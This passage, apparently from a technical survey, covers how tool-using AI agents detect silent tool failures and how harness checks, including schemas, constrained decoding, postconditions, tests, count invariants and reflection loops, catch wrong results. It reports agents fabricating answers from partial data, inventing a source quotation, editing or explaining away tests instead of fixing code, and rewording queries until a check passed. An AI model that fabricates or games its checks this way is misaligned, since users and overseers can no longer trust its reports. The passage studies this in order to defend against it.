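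The two studies probably had different results because they removed different data. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, the missing data included the value the user had asked for, so the gap was obvious. In the revenue example, the agent could still add up the remaining rows to get a total. A partial result is most misleading when the agent can still compute an answer from it.

### How often do agents notice?

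*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how agents respond to explicit errors and silent corruption during longer tasks. Six models worked on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated tools include a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In most of the 1,920 trials, the experimental software injected one fault partway through the task, and the tools worked normally afterward.

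Three of the four faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth, silent corruption, let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A separate model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This model wasn't told whether a fault had occurred, and its judgments matched a human's on 86% of a sample.

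| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated 91.3% of the explicit errors as problems, and it made almost no difference which error they saw. For silent corruption, the figure was 58.8%. Even that is flattering, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked. If they raise false alarms at that rate whatever the tool returns, they genuinely spotted only about 44% of the corrupted results:

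(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44.

The last column shows the recovery rate. Kraishan counted a task as recovered if the simulated files, accounts and bookings ended in the same state as when the same model did the task without a fault. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate below it.

Overall, agents recovered about as often when they noticed the fault (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%). They almost always noticed a missing tool, but noticing didn't give them another way to do its job. With silent corruption, they often noticed nothing and still left the stored data in the right state, because the fault changed only what they read. If the shop's agent reads the kettle's price as $43 and quotes it to the customer, the customer gets a wrong answer, but the shop's records are still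 correct, so the task would count as recovered. The error would affect the result only if the agent went on to refund $43.

When Kraishan compared trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed the fault recovered somewhat more often. When the analysis also accounted for which model was running, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Some models may be better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

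### Do reasoning models notice more?

The six models formed three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, and an instruct model, which replies more directly. On the same tasks and faults, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat the result as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Both types recovered about equally often.

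Kraishan suggests that the reasoning models adapted more despite noticing less because extra deliberation helps a model think of alternative actions more than it helps it check a value. The measurement method could also explain part of the gap. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so a reasoning model that spotted the fault and changed course without saying so may have been counted as not noticing. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote out its tool calls as ordinary text that the harness couldn't run.

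These results don't show that agents would do better without reasoning. When Kaynar and colleagues made their agents act without first writing down any reasoning, fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, with increases for every model. Kraishan's instruct models, by contrast, were told to work step by step. Perhaps a little reasoning gives an agent the chance to question a result, and a longer reasoning budget adds little.

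### Does it help to warn the agent?

In 480 of the 1,920 trials, all with the two Claude models, Kraishan told the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. The instruction made no measurable difference. The agents noticed 60.6% of silent corruptions without it and 59.6% with it.

An earlier study, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), found that models were much more accurate when warned that a tool could be wrong. It gave models arithmetic problems along with the output of a broken calculator, which had a wrong digit, magnitude or sign. The models often copied the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 could solve up to 85% of the problems on its own, but only 23% with the broken calculator. When models wrote out their reasoning, adding the sentence "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and a request to verify the output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy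 from 46% to 81% and that of Cohere's Command-R+ from 60% to 84%.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably that Sun and colleagues' models could work out the answer themselves. Asking a model to verify a sum is useful if it can do the sum, but an agent that reads an account balance usually has nothing to compare it with. *Tools Fail* also explicitly warned its models that the tool could be wrong, whereas Kraishan only asked for a check. And the calculator models had a single output to examine, while Kraishan's agents had to spot the anomaly in the middle of a longer plan.

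Stronger models also had less to gain from the warning. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 86% to 89%. In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, which was correct half the time. The warning made the smaller models reject too many correct answers. With written reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell slightly, from 70% to 67%, so a warning can make a model more suspicious without making it better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

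Some recent models do benefit from warnings during longer tasks. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a prompt warning of possible failures, on tasks that often offered an alternative tool. When a tool returned a wrong value on its first call only, the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. MiniMax-M2.7 didn't improve. The faults in this benchmark included absurd values, such as a negative stock count, which a capable model can recognise once it looks for them.

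It also helps to give the model an acceptable alternative to answering. In Sethi and colleagues' tests, telling the model to verify the result cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 6.5%. Telling it instead to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer cut them to 0.87%. The harness can read that line with ordinary code. But most of the failures in these tests were visible in the result, as a redacted field or unreadable text, so the model only had to report them.

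Instructions are much less effective at preventing fabrication when the result looks normal. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabricated answers fell from 15% to 6% of runs when the tool denied access, but went from 38% to 40% when it returned partial data. The agent that added up half of the revenue figures hadn't knowingly invented anything, so an instruction to be honest gave it no reason to doubt the total.

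## How can software check a result before the agent uses it?

Telling a model to be careful does little when a wrong result looks normal. Ordinary code in the harness can instead compare the result with a rule and block it, whatever the model makes of it. These checks (output validation) range from confirming that a result has the right format to confirming that it agrees with a database. For the refund agent, they could look like this:

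| Check | Passes | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema: the data has the right fields and types | A refund request for 34 | A request for "$34", which is text and not a number | A request for 86 |
| Constrained decoding: the model can write only output that fits the schema | A request for 34 | "$34", which the model can no longer write | A missing request for a return label |
| Range and cross-field rules | Items at $34 and $52, total $86 | A toaster at $52 and no kettle, total $86 | A kettle at its old price of $30, total $82 |
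| Postcondition: the record shows the change after the action | A $34 refund in the payment record | A success code with no refund in the record | An $86 refund that the agent requested by mistake |
| Tests: the agent's code gives the expected output | Refund code that returns 34 for the kettle | Code that returns 86 for the kettle | Code that always returns 34, if nobody tests the toaster |

The checks lower in the table catch more serious errors, but whoever writes them has to know more about the task.

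### Valid form and true content

Agents and tools usually exchange data as JSON, a text format that gives each value a name, such as "amount": 34. The harness first parses the text, which fails if, for example, a bracket is missing. It can then check the data against a schema written in JSON Schema, which *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes as a language for the structure of JSON data. The shop's schema could require an order number and an amount that is a number above zero. It could also list the permitted values of a field, which would turn some of *SilentProbe*'s silent failures into explicit errors.

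Output can fit a schema and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts into a given schema. GPT-5.4's output fit the schema 99.3% of the time, but 79.8% of its values exactly matched the correct ones. The best model for each type of source got 83.0% of values right on Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

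Exact matching is so strict that it counts "United States" as wrong if the expected answer is "American", and it also rejects a correct list in a different order. GPT-5.4 scored 86.9% with partial credit for overlapping words. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so these figures probably overstate the errors in normal use. But a schema check would still miss nearly all the remaining errors.

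### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding stops the model from writing output that breaks the schema, whereas a schema check rejects it afterwards. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of possible tokens and their probabilities. Before each choice, the decoding software rules out the tokens that can't lead to output that fits the schema. If the schema requires a number after `"amount":`, the software allows a digit but not a quotation mark, so the model can't write `"$34"`.

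In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested this on 14 tasks with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The constraint made every output fit the schema, compared with 78.6% to 100% of outputs without it, depending on the model. In one task, two models had written receipt prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks. The constraint forced them to write numbers, and their accuracy on that task rose from 0% to 100%.

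Another task required a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema accepted a list of one call. Requiring two calls would have forced it to add another, but could not have ensured that the second call was useful. A slightly larger model requested both under the constraint, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." With only 14 tasks, one output changes a model's validity rate by seven percentage points, so these examples are more informative than the rates.

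*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same limit in a larger test of tool calls. The Llama and Mistral models already wrote only valid calls, and the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5, so roughly two-thirds of the calls it repaired were still wrong.

Constrained decoding can also cause a failure and hide it. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe an agent at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values such as operating temperature from component datasheets. The agent's final answer had to fit a schema. With Claude models, the constraint applied only to the last message. The server that ran a Qwen model applied it from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a tool call. The model couldn't open the datasheet, but it filled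 in the answer anyway and invented a quotation from the source. The values were correct, so the run passed an accuracy check. Ye and Lin fixed the problem by having the model submit its answer through a tool call.

### Did the answer come from the right document?

The accuracy check missed that failure, but the log of tool calls showed it. Ye and Lin therefore wrote two rules to check the log. One flags a run that never navigated the datasheet, and the other flags a run that navigated it but never searched its text or extracted a table.

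The rules raised no alarms on 207 correct extractions and flagged all 50 runs in which the researchers had withheld the relevant tools. Those 50 detections were guaranteed, because withholding the tools removed exactly the calls that the rules check for. The 207 correct extractions covered only 25 facts, so Ye and Lin calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11% of facts.

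Neither rule can detect an agent that uses its tools on the wrong document. To study this case, the researchers ran Claude and GPT-5.1 100 times with tools that returned either nothing or text from a decoy datasheet. The agents answered in only 8 runs. All 8 answers were wrong, and six came from the decoy. In one of those six, Claude copied a row about a motor driver when asked for a light sensor's operating temperature.

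A content check caught these cases by searching the intended datasheet for the passage the agent had quoted. The agents gave a quotation in 11 of the decoy runs, and the check flagged all 11 because none of the quotations appeared in the intended datasheet.

But the check couldn't sort the 11 runs. In five of them, the agent had declined to answer, so there was no wrong value to stop. Of the six answers, only two quoted the decoy word for word. The other four paraphrased it, and an exact search would also reject a paraphrase of the right datasheet. A flag from this check is a good reason for a person to look at the run, but it doesn't prove that the value is wrong. Infineon's live service has a weaker version, which raises a flag if the search itself crashes but not if it runs normally and doesn't find the value.

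### Range and cross-field rules

A range rule limits a single value, such as by capping a refund at the item's price. A cross-field rule compares several values. In order 4471, for example, the item prices of $34 and $52 must add up to the $86 total. The record fails this check if the $34 kettle is missing, because the prices then add up to $52, or if the kettle's price comes back as $43, because they then add up to $95. An outdated record with a $30 kettle and an $82 total passes, because the total is outdated too and still matches the prices.

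People have to write such rules for each tool, so some systems learn them from past results. They look for patterns in correct results, such as a field that is always positive or a start date that always precedes the end date. Dip and colleagues tested learned rules on an API that sometimes returned a plausible but wrong count. The rules flagged 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of the runs without one. A wrong count is usually still a positive whole number of ordinary size, so it breaks none of these rules.

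A learned rule can also be a coincidence. If a rule has held for *n* correct results, Dip and colleagues estimate the chance of a false alarm on the next one as

1 / (*n* + 2).

This estimate falls to 1% only after a rule has held 98 times. The best-supported rule in one set of tests had held 52 times, which gives 1.85%. The harness therefore attaches a warning when a result breaks a learned rule, but leaves the result in place.

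### Reading the state back

A postcondition is a statement that must be true after an action has succeeded. The harness tests it by querying the system that the action was supposed to change. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of recording an invoice, where the postcondition requires that the row exists and that its invoice number and amount match the request. If the harness checked only that the row exists, it would accept a partial write that left the amount blank.

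Mansoor and colleagues' check can return "unknown" as well as true or false, because new records can take a while to appear. After an unclear result, the harness waits before checking and resends the action only if the check returns false.

They tested this in a simulation with Gemini Flash-Lite. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. In a second task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. The share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20%, and the share of successful runs rose from 64% to 100%. The comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers had told the comparison agent to retry without checking. In Li's simulation of lost replies, leading models nearly always checked without being told to. Each setting also had only 25 runs.

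The invoice postcondition also misses errors in the agent's request, because it compares the record with that request and not with what the customer wanted. If the refund agent mistakenly asks for $86 and the payment system records $86, the postcondition holds, and only a separate rule such as the refund cap would catch the error.

### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Software can check generated code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Passing these tests doesn't show that the code works on other inputs.

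*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches (changes to code) that three agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems in Python projects. The benchmark accepts a patch if it passes the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the same problem. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

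They then had a model write tests to find differences between each accepted patch and the human one, and 29.6% of the accepted patches behaved differently. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of the patches that differed by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are incorrect.

In one example, an agent tried to fix a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. In one mode, the bug made SymPy reject ordinary points too. The agent's patch turned off the check in that mode. This removed the error and the tests passed, but SymPy now accepted imaginary points there as well.

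The agents in that study are now old, but weak tests are still a problem. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) had coding agents look for bugs in 20,375 programming solutions that had passed the official tests. One agent, Codex, found 589 faulty solutions (2.9%), and five agents together found 906 (4.4%). The true number is probably higher, because the agents could count only bugs they managed to trigger.

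Some bugs appear only after a particular sequence of steps. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to copy a list but only gave the same list a second name. Any change to one "copy" also changed the other. To expose this, a test has to copy the list, change one version and then read the other. None of the 16 generated tests did this, and the program passed them all, but it failed 4 of the 8 reference tests.

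### When the agent writes its own tests

Often nobody has written tests for the code an agent is working on, so the agent writes them. If it has misunderstood the task, it can put the same mistake into the code and the tests.

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave agents 17 engineering simulation tasks and studied 249 runs in which the agent submitted a wrong program. In 71 of these runs (28.5%), the program's own tests contained the same error as the code. In one run, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the tests' expected results. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

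Other weaknesses were more common, and many runs had several. In 73.1% of runs, the tests covered too few situations, and in 70.3% they checked only general properties, such as whether a matrix was symmetric. In 12.0%, the agent changed a test or explained away its result instead of fixing the code. Language models assigned these labels, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs, so the percentages are approximate. They also cover only failed runs, so they don't measure how many errors the agents' tests prevented.

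In *TDD-Agent* (2026), most failures were programs that passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden tests. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that when agents extended their own code over several stages, their tests rarely rechecked earlier stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

A test can run the right function and still check almost nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026) measures this with mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking correct code and rerunning the tests to see whether they fail. In one case, the researchers replaced the whole body of an email-processing function with "return 0". GPT-5.4's tests still passed because they covered only messages that the program had already seen, for which 0 was the right answer.

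Agents' tests also reject correct code. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a description of the requested feature.

| Model | Test suites that accepted the correct human code | Test suites that rejected wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% |

The last column is uncertain because it covers only 7 to 20 projects per model. The tests may also have rejected some of the human code over details that the description left open. But an agent that treats every failed test as proof of a bug would often change code that was already right.

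Agents could find mistakes in their checking programs by testing them, but they tend to choose examples that can't expose the mistakes. *VerifierBench* (2026) looked at 16 checking programs that agents had written with unjustified restrictions. For eight of them, the agent had tried only solutions that the restriction already allowed. For example, one program accepted changes only in certain files, and the agent tested it with a change to one of those files.

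A separate tester may help because it doesn't start from any misreading of the task by the coder. Hamdi and colleagues paired a coding agent with a testing agent that saw the task but not the source code or the coder's conversation. The tester ran its tests on every new version and decided when to submit. The estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8% when GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone. But the lone models had to write the program in one go without running it, so the improvement could come from adding a second agent, from running and revising the code, or from both.

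### Invariants

When an agent looks up a number, there is usually no expected answer to test it against. The harness may still be able to check an invariant, which is a property that every correct result must have, such as a required relationship between several answers. If the results violate the invariant, something is wrong.

Dip and colleagues built a harness called SilentGuard around an invariant for counts. Suppose the shop has 1,000 orders, 120 of them from March, and the agent asks how many of the March orders were refunded. Let *A* be "from March" and *B* be "refunded". Every March order was either refunded or not, so

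*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*).

If 30 were refunded and 90 were not, then 30 + 90 = 120 and the identity holds. If the API ignores *B* in both queries, the harness gets 120 + 120 = 240 instead of 120. SilentGuard sends the two extra queries itself, and it can prove that the result is wrong without knowing the right one.

| What the API does | Left side | *N*(*A*) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
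| Ignores *B* | 120 + 120 | 120 | Caught |
| Reports at most 5 | 5 + 5 | 5 | Caught |
| Adds 1 to every count | 31 + 91 | 121 | Caught |
| Treats "and" as "or" | 1,120 | 120 | Caught |
| Ignores "not" | 30 + 30 | 120 | False alarm, since 30 was right |
| Counts "refunded in part" as "refunded" | 40 + 80 | 120 | Missed |

In the fourth row, the two queries together count each March order twice and every other order once, which makes 240 + 880.

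The last row shows how a fault can go undetected. If the API replaces *B* with a different condition and applies it consistently, every March order either meets that condition or doesn't, so the counts still add up. Dip and colleagues found that an API that matches only the beginning of a word goes undetected in this way. So does one that gives consistently false answers. The check should also miss an outdated copy of the database if all three counts come from that same copy. No check on *B* can help if the agent left *B* out of its query.

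The harness has to test each condition in turn. If the API ignores *A* instead of *B*, the identity still holds even though the answer includes orders from every month. The two counts on the left cover all refunded and all unrefunded orders, and the count on the right covers all orders. Swapping *A* and *B* in the identity exposes the fault. Each condition needs two extra queries, so a query with *k* conditions needs 2*k*.

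Missing data can cause a false alarm. If 10 of the March orders have no refund status and the API leaves them out of both groups, the harness gets 30 + 80 = 110 instead of 120, even though the count of 30 is right.

### Evidence, permission and enforcement

When a count fails the test, SilentGuard repeats the call once. If the count fails again, the harness removes it from the result and tells the agent to try a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined. The harness accepts a final count only if it passed the test. After rejecting two answers, the harness reports that the count is unknown.

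Dip and colleagues compared this with other methods on 36 tasks, each of which asked how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The API returned only the count, with one of six persistent faults. The figures are averages over seven open-weight models.

| Method | Wrong answers under silent faults |
|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% |
| The agent's model reviews each call before it runs | 73.8% |
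| A checklist for inspecting results | 72.3% |
| A warning that the count failed the test | 70.1% |
| The warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% |

They conclude that a guard needs three separate things: evidence that the result is wrong, permission for the agent not to answer, and enforcement by the harness.

An experiment with a judge model gives good support for the claim about evidence. Wrong answers fell substantially only when the judge had the extra counts as evidence and the harness blocked the results it flagged. Without the counts, the judge had no evidence to use, and agents gave wrong answers in 71.7% of runs when it only advised them and 70.8% when the harness blocked flagged results. With the counts, the figures were 71.2% for advice and 6.1% for blocking.

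The agents took in the warnings but often didn't act on them. In an earlier version of the warning test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, yet they still reported the failed count in 64.4% of the warned runs. Permission to abstain made this much less common, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When agents had permission but no evidence, 73.3% of their answers were wrong. With SilentGuard, no model gave wrong answers more than 3.7% of the time.

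The experiment separates the effects of enforcement and permission less cleanly. SilentGuard's message also permits the agent to say that the count cannot be determined, and the harness gives that answer itself if the agent does not. The 1.7% therefore reflects enforcement, permission and this fallback together. Hiding the failed count also matters. When the harness accepted only counts that passed the test but left the failed one visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of these came from agents that kept changing the query until another count passed.

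More capable models did not reliably make fewer errors. Without a guard, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of runs with faults, the highest rate of any model tested. A plain warning cut its rate to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the test themselves, only 4.5% of answers under faults were wrong. But their accuracy on tasks without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they refused to answer most of them. With SilentGuard, 0.5% of answers were wrong under faults and 98.1% were correct without them.

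### What does withholding a result cost?

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving none. Under faults, it reported 95.8% of counts as unknown, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, an unknown is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. On faulted runs, SilentGuard does better than no guard if

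2.4 − 1.7λ > 16.4 − 74.0λ,

or when λ is above about 0.19. A wrong answer needs to do only a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Tasks without faults hardly change the calculation, because the seven open models got 84.9% of them right with or without SilentGuard. Withholding may cost more in longer tasks, where an interruption can derail other work.

Dip and colleagues also tested a harness that recalculated a failed count by another route. It looked better on the faults they had in mind when they designed it, with 57.3% correct answers and only 3.0% wrong ones. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tasks through the harness without a model. The repairing harness returned 102 wrong counts, 49 of them marked as verified. SilentGuard returned 53 wrong counts, or 24.5%, against 61.1% with no guard. All 53 came from faults that kept the identity true, so the 1.7% applies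 only to faults that the identity can expose.

Repeating every call works better than SilentGuard when a fault clears quickly. On Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, when only the first call to a tool was faulty, sending every call twice and using the second result had a 60.4% success rate, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. SilentGuard had no exact invariants to check for the benchmark's tools, so it could only repeat suspicious calls and warn the agent. But sending every call twice also repeated 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

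The hardest test used nine real research APIs and documentation in which one filter had a slightly wrong name. ChEMBL, a database of molecules, ignored one such filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. With no guard, 89.8% of the agents' answers were wrong. SilentGuard cut this to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%.

The count identity contributed little to that improvement. SilentGuard also rejects any request with a parameter that isn't in the API's published list, and with this check alone, 21.0% of answers were wrong. The agent received an explicit error and could correct the name. Most of the remaining errors involved services that take their filters inside a free-text query, where the harness has no parameter name to look up. Dip and colleagues replayed 60 wrong answers from such services, and the identity would have caught only 8. In 38 cases, the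 identity held because the agent had written the wrong query and the service had answered it consistently.

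## How does an agent turn a detected failure into a better attempt?

A failed check shows that something is wrong, but rarely how to fix it. If the harness blocks the refund agent's $86 request for exceeding the item's price, the agent needs an idea of what caused the failure to know what to change. In many systems, the model therefore reviews its earlier work and writes down what to change, a step known as reflection.

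### Learning from a failed attempt

*Reflexion* is the best-known design of this kind. Shinn and colleagues arranged it as a loop:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator, which can be a simple rule, a set of tests or another model call, scores the attempt.
3. If the attempt failed, the model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a short new lesson.
4. The harness adds the lesson to a memory that holds one to three of them, resets the task and starts again.

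The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. The model never changes, because the lesson is only text it reads at the start of the next attempt.

One test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, whose responses served as the outside evidence. The harness had the agent reflect if it had repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. With lessons, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts. An agent that started over without lessons stopped improving after the sixth or seventh attempt.

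The simulation can return every object to its place between attempts, but restarting the refund agent doesn't recover an $86 refund that has already been sent. The agent could therefore use this loop only for plans, drafts and calls that the harness has blocked.

### When the evaluator is wrong

For programming tasks, the evaluator was a set of up to six tests that the model wrote itself and the harness ran. The GPT-4 results on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, show how much the loop depends on those tests.

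| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Share of programs passing the agent's tests that were wrong | Share of programs failing the agent's tests that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

Shinn and colleagues attribute the poor result on MBPP in Python to false passes, where a wrong program passes the agent's tests, so the loop stops and the agent submits it. False passes were far more common on MBPP than on HumanEval, which helps explain why Reflexion gained so much less on MBPP.

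False passes can't be the whole explanation, because they were about as common on MBPP in Rust, where Reflexion still raised accuracy. A false pass also leaves a wrong program unchanged, so to score below GPT-4 alone, the agent must have broken some correct programs, unless its first drafts happened to be worse. It had many chances to break them, since 59% of the programs that failed its tests on MBPP in Python were correct. Shinn and colleagues considered these false alarms less serious than false passes because the model can identify a bad test and keep its code, but it may not always have done so.

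On the 50 Rust problems, the agent solved 60% with no loop. With written lessons but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already right. With tests but no written lessons, it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the order of these results is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

### Checking an answer with a tool

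An agent can also look for outside evidence before it returns its first answer. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model drafted an answer, checked it with a tool, wrote a critique based on the result, and revised the answer. For factual questions, the model wrote search queries and read up to 400 characters from the top Google result. For mathematics, it wrote a program, and a Python interpreter returned either an error message or the computed answer. The model revised up to three or four times, stopping early if the answer stayed the same twice in a row.

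On factual questions, the loop raised ChatGPT's F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, by 7.7 points. When the model had to make up its own evidence instead of searching, the gain was 2.3 points. An older model gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it. (Some of the largest early gains from both Reflexion and CRITIC came from tests in which the loop knew the right answer.)

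The interpreter made less difference. ChatGPT's accuracy in mathematics rose by 7.0 points on average with the interpreter's output and by 5.5 without it, so most of the improvement came from having the model review its program again. This supports the use of outside evidence less strongly than Gou and colleagues suggest. The interpreter probably added little because its output can show that a program runs and what number it produces, but not whether that number answers the question.

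A third experiment used Perspective, a service that scores how toxic a text is. ChatGPT originally wrote at least one toxic text in 25 tries for 19.2% of prompts. Revising with Perspective's scores reduced this to 4.0%, while revising with the model's own scores raised it to 22.3%. Perspective also graded the final texts, so the experiment shows that a model can improve a score it is allowed to see, but not necessarily that its text became less toxic.

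### Why a lesson needs the right cause

Suppose the harness blocks the $86 refund, and the agent writes the lesson "large refunds fail, so split them into smaller ones". It then refunds $34 for the kettle and $52 for the toaster. Neither refund exceeds the price of its item, so both pass the check, and the shop still loses the $52. A better lesson would have been "the customer only asked about the kettle". The error message is consistent with both lessons, so the agent has to check the customer's request to tell which is right.

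In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of feedback in words, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write that the main weakness of critiques based on tools is that the model can draw the wrong conclusion about what caused the tool's output, even when that output is accurate.

*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send a message to someone called Frank. The tool returns the error "Sender or receiver does not exist". The agent assumes the receiver is the problem, asks the user to confirm Frank's name, then retries with his phone number and his email address. Every attempt fails because the agent has entered the sender's name as "user". In a second run, with one helper that plans the steps and another that checks them, the agent asks for both names, learns that the sender is called Grace, and sends the message.

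An agent's lesson can also be wrong about the cause of a failure and still help. In one of Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld examples, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp, but then walked to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there. Its lesson was that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the next attempt, it picked up the mug first again and succeeded. Another part of the lesson, which recorded that the lamp was on desk 1, seems to have helped instead. A better second attempt is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood why the first one failed.

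### Finding the first decisive error

In a long run, the cause may lie many steps before the failure becomes visible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same trajectory with step *t* corrected, everything before it unchanged and everything after it adjusted to follow correctly. For a failed run, the step to find is the earliest decisive one:

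*t*\* = min {*t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0}.

Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, wrongly concludes that the customer wants a refund for both items, requests an $86 refund and writes to the customer. Correcting the final message wouldn't bring the money back. Correcting either the conclusion or the request would prevent the loss, and the conclusion came first, so it is the first decisive error. If the agent learns a lesson only about the request, it might misread the customer again on the next attempt.

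The definition depends on a run that never happened, which people usually have to imagine. To build a dataset called Who&When, three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids this guesswork. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own.

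When Zhang and colleagues asked models to find the decisive step in Who&When, the best method was right 14.2% of the time. On long runs from a hand-built system, no method was right more than 8.8% of the time.

A failed run usually contains many errors. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.6 errors per run, only one of which was the first decisive error. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the others. A detector that stops at the first mistake will therefore often choose a harmless one.

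TRAJDEBUG, a diagnostic system, uses a model to narrow down the candidate errors in stages. It keeps the current step in full and shortens distant ones. To report an error, the model must quote both the wrong statement and the text it contradicts, such as "refund $86" and "the kettle arrived cracked". The system then groups repeated appearances of the same error, so that a wrong plan and the call that follows from it count as one. It drops errors that the agent repaired with little effort or that had no visible effect. The model then chooses among the errors that did lasting damage or took more than half of the run to fix.

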